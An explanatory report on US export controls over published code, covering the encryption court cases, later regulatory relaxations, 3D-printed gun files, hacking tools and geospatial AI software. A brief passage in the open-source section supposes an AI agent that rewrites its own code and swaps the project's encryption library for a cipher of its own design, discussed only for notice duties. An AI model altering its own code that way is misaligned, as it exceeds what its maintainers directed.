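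Karn had tried this, and the results gave the government evidence for its argument. After scanning the listing for the cipher Triple DES, Karn corrected characters that the scanner had misread, such as a zero taken for the letter O. Compiling the code exposed more errors, and the book itself contained mistakes. The corrected program failed its test twice, and Karn needed another hour to find the last error. The U.S. Departments of State and Commerce counted five times that Karn had to fix something, and noted that a user without Karn's expertise would have found it harder.

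This shows that the distinction had a rational basis, but it may have accomplished little, because one skilled person abroad only had to correct the listing once and could then pass a working file to everyone else. PGP's supporters used the exemption deliberately. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, a participant recalls secretly packing a copy of the book of PGP source code and handing it to another activist, who took it to FedEx. Within days, a Swedish website displayed the FedEx slip. The Commerce Department then telephoned one of the participant's colleagues, so even exporting a book could draw the government's attention.

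The exemption for print weakened the control in practice but made it easier to defend in court. Extending the control to paper would have meant requiring licenses for books, which is much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

Karn's case ended without another ruling on the merits. New rules in January 2000 made publicly available encryption source code effectively free to export, and Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot, since no live dispute remained. "For all practical purposes I got everything I wanted," Karn wrote.

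### Bernstein and the program called Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The ITAR controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a fixed-size output that cannot feasibly be reversed to recover the original. Snuffle was a method for building an encryption system around such a function. It was partly a political argument, because it showed how little the controlled software differed from the uncontrolled. Bernstein left out the hash function, so the program could not encrypt anything as written.

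Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish three things: a mathematical paper about the method, the source code, and instructions in English that translated the code into prose. The department said he needed one for all three. In June 1995, after Bernstein had sued, it conceded that the paper did not need a license, but it still claimed control over the English instructions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the functional rationale, since no computer of the time could run English prose.

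Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco sided with Bernstein repeatedly. She first ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In December 1996 she held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government was already moving encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added that department to the lawsuit, and in August 1997 Patel struck down its rules too. One ground she gave in the 1997 opinion was that the rules singled out encryption software for different treatment. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or others who used, discussed or published his program, but put the order on hold while the government appealed.

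On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion is the best-known judicial criticism of the encryption rules, but its reasoning is narrower than commonly believed.

Bernstein had not applied for a license. He challenged the licensing system "on its face", meaning he objected to the rules as written and not to a particular refusal. A court allows this if the rules give officials substantial power to discriminate among speakers or ideas and are closely enough connected to expression. Fletcher found that a standard of "national security and foreign policy interests" was "little better than no constraint at all". The evidence also persuaded her that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

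The government replied that source code is different because it can control a computer directly without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered first that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until someone compiles it. This answer is weakened by a fact in the government's brief in Karn's case, which is that programs in some languages run directly from the source code, with a second program translating as they go. (Python works in roughly this way.) Her second answer does not depend on how a computer handles the code. She rejected the idea that "one drop" of functionality removes all constitutional protection, and observed that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, which surely would not allow the government to license speech.

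Fletcher then tested the licensing procedure against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a licensing system for speech needs a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a court, and the censor may also have to prove in court that the restriction is justified. Fletcher held the encryption rules unconstitutional because they excluded judicial review and had no firm time limit, since an application could remain before the president indefinitely.

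The opinion therefore left open the possibility that requiring a license to publish encryption code could be lawful if the system had precise criteria, firm deadlines and access to a court. Fletcher emphasized that much software is not expressive, gave no opinion on object code, and did not decide whether the rules were aimed at the content of speech. The government had also not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, one of the few grounds on which the Supreme Court has suggested a prior restraint could be lawful.

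Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. In his view, source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and most people who export it are supplying that tool, not discussing ideas. He pointed to the exemption for printed code as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress academic discussion. But he thought Bernstein might have a valid claim about his own publications, and would have sent the case back for Patel to consider it. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but thought Nelson's argument had merit, and suggested the Supreme Court might take the case.

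The panel's decision stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999) announced in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that a majority of the eligible judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and that the opinion was withdrawn. A withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, even within the Ninth Circuit. Lawyers can still use its reasoning in their arguments, but judges are free to ignore it.

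The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and that April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the remaining restrictions. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research, according to *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003).

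Accounts of how the case ended differ. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says Patel ruled for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. McCullagh reported a dismissal in October 2003, after the government's assurances, and said Bernstein could return to court if there was a serious threat of enforcement. According to Bernstein's own site, cr.yp.to, the case was not "ripe", or ready for a court to decide. Whichever account is right, the final ruling did not address whether the remaining restrictions were constitutional.

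### Junger and the course website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. He sued in August 1996, and in June 1997 asked the Commerce Department to classify his material. The department put four of his five programs under 5D002. It also decided that he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook without a license because of the print exemption, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained any 5D002 software.

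Junger did not apply for a license. In July 1998, Judge James Gwin of the federal district court in northern Ohio ruled against him. The judge reasoned that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and that most people export it to transfer a capability, not to communicate ideas.

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on April 4, 2000. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment protects source code because code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer ...". He compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The holding is broader than Fletcher's in one respect, because she limited hers to encryption source code as cryptographers use it.

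Martin considered a program's function relevant to how far the government may regulate it, though not to whether the First Amendment applies. He indicated that the intermediate scrutiny of *O'Brien* was appropriate. Under that test, the government would have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would reduce them directly and materially. Richey had applied a version of the same test to Karn's disk but refused to examine the government's evidence of harm. Under Martin's approach, the argument that foreigners already had the code could matter a great deal, because controlling code that is already abroad may not reduce the harm.

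Martin also recognized that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech, but said the evidence so far did not show whether it did in this case. The panel did not apply the test. The rules had changed in January, so the panel sent the case back for the district court to decide first whether Junger could still challenge the new version on its face.

The holding that source code is protected speech binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Courts elsewhere may follow it but don't have to. The court did not decide whether licensing encryption code was unconstitutional, so the case is not precedent anywhere for the claim that it was. The government can still restrict protected speech if it justifies the restriction.

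### How unfinished cases came to look settled

Some participants made the results sound more final than they were. In June 2000, Karn wrote that "two separate appellate courts" had now held that the First Amendment protected source code. The Sixth Circuit had, but the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion almost nine months earlier. *The History of Code is Free Speech* tells the story of the PGP book under the heading "Thus ended export controls on cryptography". The book was already exempt, so shipping it could not end the controls on electronic copies. After the Junger decision, the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* announced more accurately that the First Amendment applies to programming code.

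The government's changes to the rules also kept the courts from reaching a final answer. The move to the Commerce Department took effect while Karn's appeal was pending and gave the D.C. Circuit a reason to send the case back. The January 2000 changes ended Karn's case, came before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's, and altered the rules the Sixth Circuit was reviewing. McCullagh reported that Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the regulations to derail his case, and that people credited the three lawsuits with forcing the government to scale back its controls. Both accounts may be right. A commentator quoted in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* called the ending "inconclusive" and blamed a government practice of saying it did not intend to enforce such restrictions so that courts would dismiss the challenges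 as moot.

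## How did the government retreat from controlling published encryption code, and what did it keep?

In January 2000, the Commerce Department began letting people post encryption source code online without a license, as long as they told the government where to find it. This changed the rules at issue in the Karn, Bernstein and Junger cases before those cases were resolved. The department loosened the rules further in 2011, 2016 and 2021, and most open-source projects that use encryption no longer have to notify the government. But it made these changes as a matter of policy, and under its regulations, publishing encryption software still does not by default free it from control by itself.

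### Posting without a license

The Clinton administration announced a new encryption policy on September 16, 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on January 14. Companies could now sell encryption products of any strength to private customers in most countries, usually after a one-time government review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a license, except for ordinary retail products.

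Published source code got easier terms and needed no review. The Bureau of Export Administration added it to an existing license exception, Technology and Software Unrestricted (TSU), in a new section 740.13(e). To use the exception, a person had to send the agency the code's web address, or a copy of the code, by the time of export. A second copy of the notice went to an official at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The agency estimated that a notice would take five minutes. People who later used or passed on the code did not have to send another notice.

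People who posted source code were also exempt from some duties that applied to other encryption software. Sellers of certain compiled programs had to screen downloads, for instance by checking that a foreign computer's address did not end in ".mil" or ".gouv". People who posted source code did not have to screen anyone, and they could help foreigners work with the code. They could not knowingly send it to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there.

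An item exported under a license exception is still controlled. The agency wrote into section 734.7 that published encryption software "remains subject to the EAR." It also kept the 1996 definition that counted posting a program online as an export, except for source code that met the new conditions. A programmer who posted an encryption program but forgot to send the required email had therefore still exported it without authorization.

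TSU at first excluded code whose author charged royalties on products built with it, though that code could be exported under a different exception with the same notice. In 2002 the agency, by then renamed BIS, extended TSU to all publicly available encryption source code (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002) and to the object code compiled from it.

### Compiled programs in 2011, source code in 2016

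On January 7, 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most published encryption object code from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed object code whose source code was also public and had met the notice requirement, along with mass-market software, such as a free consumer program, once its maker had classified it properly. BIS reasoned that its rules did not stop anyone from making such software public and that anyone could download it once it was public, so removing it from the regulations would have "no effect on export control policy".

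That reasoning seems to apply equally to published source code, but BIS kept source code under control and did not say why. Most likely, BIS wanted to keep the notice that the license exception for source code required, and it may have thought it could do so only by keeping the code under control.

The result fit poorly with President Clinton's 1996 order, which had justified the controls by what encryption programs do, not by the ideas in them. From 2011 the government no longer controlled published object code, which is ready to run, but it still controlled published source code, which has the better claim to be speech.

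There was a precedent for treating source code more strictly. In the early 1990s, the State Department sometimes transferred a commercial program to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), it usually transferred only the object code, which users cannot easily modify, and kept the source code on the Munitions List. (The Council is the research arm of the US National Academies.)

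In September 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security released published encryption source code from the Export Administration Regulations, provided that the required notice had been submitted. It made the change in a rule mostly about other goods, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016), which removed section 740.13(e) and moved its provision to section 742.15(b). The notice requirement stayed the same.

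The difference mattered little to a programmer posting code, but it mattered more for what people did with the code afterwards. While the code was under a license exception, the EAR's bans on supplying embargoed countries and barred persons still applied, so emailing a copy to a known user in Iran could violate them. After 2016 those bans no longer applied to the code itself, although the Treasury's sanctions are separate.

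### The end of most notices

On March 29, 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring notice of published encryption source code unless the code uses "non-standard cryptography". According to its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), BIS made the change to reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security and foreign policy objectives. BIS expected the change to cut notices about published encryption software by 80 percent.

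Two provisions now govern such code, and they are not fully consistent. Section 734.7(b), in the eCFR's *Published*, keeps published software under ECCN 5D002 subject to the EAR unless it is object code whose source code meets the conditions of section 742.15(b). Read alone, that would leave all published encryption source code subject to the EAR, because the only exception is for object code. But section 742.15(b), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, provides that publicly available source code under 5D002 is not subject to the EAR, as long as its publisher sends any required notice. BIS's text of section 734.17, which defines the export of encryption software, is consistent with section 742.15(b).

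The sensible reading is that published source code is outside the EAR and section 734.7(b) is poorly drafted. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) has the same wording, so it is not a recent mistake.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, says that public encryption source code is outside the regulations "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent", but it does not mention that most projects no longer have to send one. The regulation governs where it differs from the guidance.

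### What an open-source project has to do today

A project that writes a messaging program using an established cipher from an international standard can allow downloads from anywhere, without having to email anyone, if its source code is on a public website. If it also offers a compiled version, it should keep the matching source code public, because the compiled version's status depends on it.

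The rules are harder to apply to a project that invents its own cipher. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* quotes the EAR's definition of non-standard cryptography, which covers "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality", including algorithms that no recognized standards body has approved and that "have not otherwise been published". But a project that posts its source code has arguably published the algorithm. The Linux Foundation concludes that non-standard cryptography is therefore rare in open-source software.

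Taken to its limit, that argument would leave the notice requirement with nothing to cover, because the requirement applies only to code that is already public. BIS presumably meant it to cover something, since it estimated that about a fifth of the notices would remain. The test may be whether the algorithm was public *before* the project posted it. A home-made cipher first published in the project's repository would then be non-standard, and the project would have to send a notice.

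Such a project is safer sending the email before it posts the code, since the email takes minutes and omitting it could make the posting an unlicensed export. The email goes to BIS and to the Encryption Request Coordinator at the NSA, and contains either the code's web address or a copy of the code. A project that gives the address has to write again only if the address changes, while one that sends a copy must send a new one whenever it changes the cryptography. The Linux Foundation advises projects to publish their notices and to keep proof of delivery somewhere other than one maintainer's mailbox.

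An AI agent framework may include an encryption library to protect its connection to a model provider and to store passwords. If the library uses standard methods and all the source code is public, the framework is outside the EAR, and its publisher doesn't have to notify the government. The encryption rules apply in the same way however capable the agent is.

A company that builds a closed product on the framework, however, has to evaluate the whole product as a new item, even if the library inside it is unchanged. BIS warns that an item is not public "merely because it incorporates or calls to" open-source code. The company can probably still export the product without applying for a license, because another license exception, ENC, covers most encryption items, but it may have to classify the product or report it first. If the product is a mass-market app offered as a free download, it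 is no longer subject to the EAR once the company has finished those steps.

An agent that rewrites its own code could also create a reporting duty for a public project. If the agent replaces the standard encryption library with a cipher of its own design and the maintainers publish the result, they might have to notify the government. The provision that exempts updates from reporting would not apply, because it covers only code at a location the maintainers have already reported, and this project never had to report one.

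### Why the government gave way

The government changed its encryption policy abruptly in 1999. In July, Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about encryption (McCullagh, *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, 1999). In September, she and the deputy secretary of defense took part in the White House briefing that presented the new policy (*Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999).

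Trade is the best-documented reason for the retreat. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) names electronic commerce as one of the national interests at stake, along with law enforcement, national security and privacy. In the January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration promised US companies new opportunities to sell abroad. It also reported companies' fear that the European Union would let encryption products move freely among its members, and promised to keep American exporters from falling behind. Six months later, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) announced easier sales to Europe and other partners to assure the "continued competitiveness of U.S. industry". The Bureau put this change into effect in October with a rule in the Federal Register (2000).

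These are the reasons the government chose to give publicly, so they may be incomplete. They also don't explain why code that people gave away got the lightest treatment, since its authors had no sales to lose. The agency explained that treatment by saying it was taking into account, "in part", the open-source approach to software development.

Press coverage at the time put more weight on politics. According to CIOL, a technology news site, observers thought that Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had acted just before events would have ended the rules anyway. Congress was advancing several bills to loosen them, and pressure from industry was hurting the Democrats before the 2000 election. The observers also mentioned the *Bernstein* decision of May 1999.

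The timing supports the idea that the courts mattered. When the administration announced the policy, the Ninth Circuit panel's opinion against the encryption rules was still in force, and the court withdrew it two weeks later. The January rule then removed the license requirement for the kind of code that Bernstein and Junger wanted to post. But the panel had ruled only on source code, and no court had told the government to lift controls on commercial products, which was the larger part of the reform. The changes of 2011, 2016 and 2021 all came after Bernstein's case ended in 2003. The lawsuits may well explain why source code got its own rule with no review, but they explain much less of the other changes.

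It is harder to show that the government gave in because foreigners already had strong encryption. Officials knew the argument. Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* discusses a study of foreign availability by the Commerce Department and the NSA. But Clinton's 1996 order had ruled out foreign availability as a ground for relaxing the controls, and BIS did not give it as a reason for freeing source code in January 2000. The official documents do show worry about losing customers to foreign competitors, which is a related concern but not a reason to free code that nobody sells. BIS came closest to citing foreign availability in 2011, when it said that anyone could download published software. That statement concerned copies of the American program itself, and BIS made it eleven years after it had stopped requiring a license to post source code.

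The National Research Council's 1996 report comes closest to predicting what happened. Its fourth recommendation was that controls "should be progressively relaxed but not eliminated", according to the text Gilmore (1996) posted in *NRC Cryptography Report*. But by the council's own history, the government had been relaxing them since 1983, and Clinton kept the license requirement for published code in November 1996, about six months after the report came out. The report may have made further relaxation more respectable, but it is not credited in the later rules.

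According to the report, senior intelligence officials told the committee that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline, partly because encryption was spreading. If the controls could only delay this decline, the agencies had less reason to keep defending them, particularly as the commercial cost rose.

The evidence points to commercial and political pressure as the main cause of the 1999 decision, though the court cases probably shaped how it treated source code. The later steps seem more administrative. BIS justified them mainly as simplifying the rules and reducing paperwork, and the old license requirement for published code had ended long before.

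### What the government kept

The National Research Council found that the controls of the 1990s were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products through licensing. In 2000 the government stopped trying to delay the spread of published source code, but it kept some monitoring by collecting notices of what was online and where. Since 2021 it has asked for notices only about cryptography that its experts cannot look up in a published standard.

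The government has also kept its legal position. Section 742.15 still opens with the functional rationale of Clinton's order, and it still requires a license to send encryption software to any country except Canada, unless an exception applies. Officials still decide applications case by case, under the same broad standard that the *Bernstein* majority criticized. Under the 1996 definition, posting encryption software still counts as an export if the software does not meet the conditions for publication.

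BIS worded its concessions as decisions not to use a power it had. In 2011, for example, it wrote that its "regulatory discretion should no longer be exercised" to keep certain object code under control.

The government could reverse these changes quickly. The January 2000 rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, because the agency treated it as a matter of military and foreign affairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued the 2021 rule without prior comment, under an exemption in ECRA. BIS could use the same exemption to bring back the notice requirement for every published encryption program.

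## Has published code of any other kind been controlled?

Apart from encryption software, the only published code that BIS controls is files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use to make a gun. This exception came out of a long dispute between the State Department, a group that wanted to post such files online, and US states that wanted to stop the group. BIS has also written controls on hacking tools and on one type of AI software, but they don't cover published copies.

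### A pistol anyone could download

Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, publishes files for making guns. Starting in 2012, it posted files for a trigger guard, two receivers, a magazine for the AR-15 rifle and a mostly plastic single-shot pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them "hundreds of thousands of times", according to Judge Edith Jones's dissent in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

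A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of material, and a computer-controlled milling machine carves one out of a block. With the right file, either can make the part of a rifle that federal law treats as the firearm. On an AR-15 this is the lower receiver, which the other parts attach to and which ordinarily has the serial number. Buying one may require a background check, while people can usually buy the other parts anonymously. Americans may also make a receiver for themselves without a serial number, and Defense Distributed's files, which the group wanted to give to the whole world, let them do it with little skill.

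On May 8, 2013, the State Department, which then licensed most firearms exports, told Defense Distributed to take the files down. It said that the files might be technical data for weapons on the US Munitions List, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export that needed prior approval. Defense Distributed complied and asked the department to classify the files. The rules called for an answer within 45 days, but the department took nearly two years. Other websites, including the Pirate Bay, kept offering the files throughout.

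Jones wrote that in almost forty years of munitions controls, the department had never before tried to enforce them against someone for posting files online. (Prosecutors had investigated Phil Zimmermann over PGP but never charged him.) The department also let Defense Distributed export its desktop milling machine, the Ghost Gunner, along with the manual. It objected only to the files the machine uses to cut a receiver.

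### The Fifth Circuit avoids the speech question

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the approval requirement was a prior restraint on speech. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it post files while the case continued. To get one, a party must show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that this harm outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest. A federal district court in Texas denied the request, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the denial two to one in September 2016.

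Judge Eugene Davis's majority opinion ruled for the government because wrongly granting the injunction would do more lasting harm than wrongly refusing it. If the court refused it and Defense Distributed later won, the group would have lost its rights only temporarily, whereas new files posted under an injunction would stay online "essentially forever" on foreign websites even if the government later won. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the approval requirement was an unlawful prior restraint.

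This reasoning could apply to almost any code, because nobody can recall a file that has spread online. If a court accepts that the government has a serious security interest, the code's author may have to wait years for a ruling on the merits. The argument is weaker for code that is already public, and the majority relied heavily on the new files that Defense Distributed planned to release. Jones pointed out that the world already had plenty of small arms. Davis replied for the majority that the world was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms", at least not among people with almost no technical skill.

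Jones thought the court should have addressed the speech question. In her view, the department was restricting speech because of its content and imposing a prior restraint. She said her colleagues had excused this with "a rote incantation of national security". The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case in 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in 2018.

### The settlement

The government had won at every stage, but it settled in 2018. The fullest criticism of the settlement is Judge Robert Whaley's dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). According to Whaley, the State Department agreed to start a rulemaking to remove Defense Distributed's files from the Munitions List. On May 24, 2018, the State and Commerce Departments proposed moving many firearms, and the files for making them, to Commerce's jurisdiction.

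That move would have freed the files, because the EAR at the time exempted them once someone had posted them.

The comment period closed on July 9, a few weeks before the settlement became public. The departments had received about 3,000 comments, few of which mentioned gun files. Once the settlement was known, the government received more than 106,000 emails about the files. Whaley thought the State Department had deliberately kept the settlement secret and noted that it never explained why it gave up a case it was winning.

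In the settlement, the government also agreed to let Defense Distributed publish before the rulemaking was finished. A group of states sued in Seattle in July 2018, and Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the permission within days. He ruled for the states again in November 2019. An appeal was pending when the new rules came out, and the Ninth Circuit later dismissed it as moot.

### Why BIS made an exception

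The two departments issued their final rules on January 23, 2020. In 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had thought the ordinary exclusion for published material was adequate for gun files. But its final rule, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), added section 734.7(c), which keeps some gun files subject to the EAR even after someone posts them. Sending firearms production technology to any country requires authorization, so anyone who wants to put a covered file on an open website now needs BIS's permission.

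BIS conceded that 3D-printed guns had no significant military usefulness, but it worried about traffickers, terrorists and other hostile groups, and about harm to American efforts to stop the illicit gun trade. Some commenters objected that books, magazines and videos already explain how to make guns. BIS accepted that such information was often widely available, but said the danger came from "easy and untraceable distribution in electronic format".

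The Bureau of Industry and Security also argued the rule was consistent with the First Amendment. It called the files "functional in nature", because they can cause a machine to produce a gun, and said people remained free to communicate ideas about them. President Clinton had justified the encryption controls in much the same way in his 1996 order. Neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Ninth Circuit decided whether this argument is valid for gun files.

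### What section 734.7(c) covers

Section 734.7(c) is narrow because a file must meet several conditions. One is that, according to the eCFR, the file must be for producing a firearm, frame or receiver controlled under ECCN 0A501, 0A506, 0A507 or 0A509. These entries cover rifles, pistols, revolvers and related parts. Shotguns are under 0A502 and 0A508, which the section does not mention, so a published file for printing a shotgun appears to be outside the EAR, though BIS did not explain why. The section does not cover fully automatic weapons either, because they remain on the State Department's list.

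The control also applies only if someone has posted the file on the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not restrict books and magazines like those in a public library. People in the United States may also develop and discuss the files, or send them to each other by hand or mail, as long as they do not release them to a foreign person. In Karn's case, the government similarly let the printed code go abroad but not the disk. The distinction is easier to justify here because a milling machine can't use printed code.

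The file must be in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code" and be ready for a machine to use in making the gun. This excludes essays, drawings and general explanations, but it is unclear which design files count as ready. G-code lists the movements a machine should make. AMF describes only an object's shape, which other software normally has to convert into movements before a printer can use it. The same is true of .stl, the usual format for Defense Distributed's printing files, so if AMF counts as ready, .stl probably should too. On a stricter reading, neither would count, and a publisher could avoid the control by posting a design that free software converts in minutes.

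Finally, the machine must be able to use the file to produce a frame, a receiver or a complete firearm. BIS chose these items to match the definition of a firearm in the Gun Control Act, the main federal gun law. Under this test, Defense Distributed could now post its original files for the trigger guard and the magazine without a license. It would need a license to post the files for the two receivers and the Liberator if they were in a covered format.

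### The states lose in the Ninth Circuit

Gun-control advocates thought the rule was too weak. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rules came out. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, which led the case, called the new regulations "toothless". Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* repeats the states' argument that moving the files to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" them.

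The states relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which generally requires agencies to take public comments on new rules and lets people challenge those rules in court. They objected that the public had no chance to comment on section 734.7(c), which was not in the 2018 proposal. On March 6, 2020, Judge Richard Jones of the federal district court in Seattle blocked the State Department's rule as it applied to gun files. Those files stayed under the State Department's control, while most of the firearms in the rule moved to Commerce.

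A Ninth Circuit panel reversed that decision on April 27, 2021, and ordered the district court to dismiss the case. Judge Ryan Nelson's majority opinion held that courts could not review either department's rule. The Arms Export Control Act bars judicial review when the government designates an item as a defense article, and Nelson read this to include removing an item from the list. Judge Whaley disagreed, arguing that Congress had treated removals separately and had not clearly barred courts from reviewing them.

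The panel's ruling on BIS matters more for other kinds of code, and Whaley agreed with the majority on it. ECRA exempts BIS's work under that statute from the APA's main requirements for rulemaking and judicial review. Nelson added that the APA contains the federal government's consent to be sued over agency actions. Since that consent doesn't extend to BIS's work under ECRA, the government was immune from the states' suit.

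The states wanted stricter control, but the holding would also prevent a developer in the Ninth Circuit who wanted less control from using the APA to argue that BIS had acted without good reason or without asking for comments. The panel did not decide whether a court could hear a claim that the rule violated free speech, because the states had not made one.

### The rule today

The injunction ended on May 26, 2021, when the Ninth Circuit's decision took effect, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). Section 734.7(c) has applied since then and was still in force in August 2026.

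BIS has since reorganized the list of firearms, but the control on gun files has stayed in place under both Republican and Democratic administrations. In April 2024 BIS created separate entries for semi-automatic rifles, pistols and shotguns and for some of their parts. In September 2025 it said it was rescinding the whole 2024 rule, but according to the law firm Thompson Hine, it kept the new entries for semi-automatic guns in simplified form and largely restored the earlier licensing policies.

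BIS does not appear to have brought a prominent enforcement case under section 734.7(c). It may not need to bring many, because a warning letter was enough to make Defense Distributed take its files down in 2013. Such letters are often private, so it is hard to tell from the lack of well-known cases how many people the rule has deterred.

### Hacking tools

In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control software connected with "intrusion software", largely in response to companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The agreement defined intrusion software as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run outside instructions. It controlled systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and technology for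 developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself.

In May 2015, BIS proposed a rule to carry this out. The rule would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no license exceptions. BIS would have presumptively denied licenses for products that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

Security researchers objected that they needed the same tools and knowledge to protect computers. A company that tests its clients' defenses has to break into their systems, and a researcher often has to write a working exploit to convince a manufacturer that a flaw is real. The deemed export rule made the problem worse for companies with foreign employees. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses because its engineers discussed vulnerabilities with colleagues around the world in emails,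 bug reports and even conversations.

The exclusion for published material solved only part of the problem, because security work depends on keeping some information private for a time. A researcher might have needed a license to warn a foreign manufacturer privately but would not have needed one to publish an exploit to everyone, including criminals, so the proposal could have encouraged the less responsible choice.

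BIS never finalized the 2015 proposal. In 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the agreement instead, and the Wassenaar members revised it in December 2017. They changed the broad language about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

In October 2021, BIS issued a new rule, based on the revised agreement, that took effect in March 2022. It included License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows many exports without an application. ACE does not cover embargoed countries or most government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into systems without permission.

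BIS did not add hacking tools to the exceptions in section 734.7. The eCFR lists every amendment to the section since 2016, and none is from 2021 or 2022. A hacking toolkit that anyone can download and redistribute is therefore outside the EAR, while a private toolkit that does the same thing may need a license or have to qualify for License Exception ACE.

### Software for analyzing satellite images

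On January 6, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed an early US control on a specific type of AI software. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered certain software for training neural networks to find objects in images of the Earth's surface and in point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps made of data points. Exporting this software to any country except Canada required a license, and the only license exception was for the US government's own use.

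The definition was detailed. The software had to be specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images, to automate this analysis. It also had to have all of the following features:

- a graphical interface in which a user picks out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house
- a step that adjusts the examples for scale, color and rotation
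- training the network on those examples
- using the trained network to find the object by matching its rotational pattern.

A program that did everything else but ran from a command line was outside the definition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the software in its temporary 0Y521 series, under ECCN 0D521. The bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created the series for sensitive items that no existing entry described. BIS can add an item if the Departments of Defense and State agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. The software rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS accepted comments only afterwards.

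A 0Y521 classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed that other countries adopt the same control. Any further extension requires the head of BIS to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy. When the classification expires, an item that BIS has not moved to a permanent entry becomes EAR99. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) pointed out that the software control was not one of the controls on emerging technologies that ECRA had required the government to develop. But BIS later called the software an emerging technology and described its actions as consistent with ECRA's provision on such technologies.

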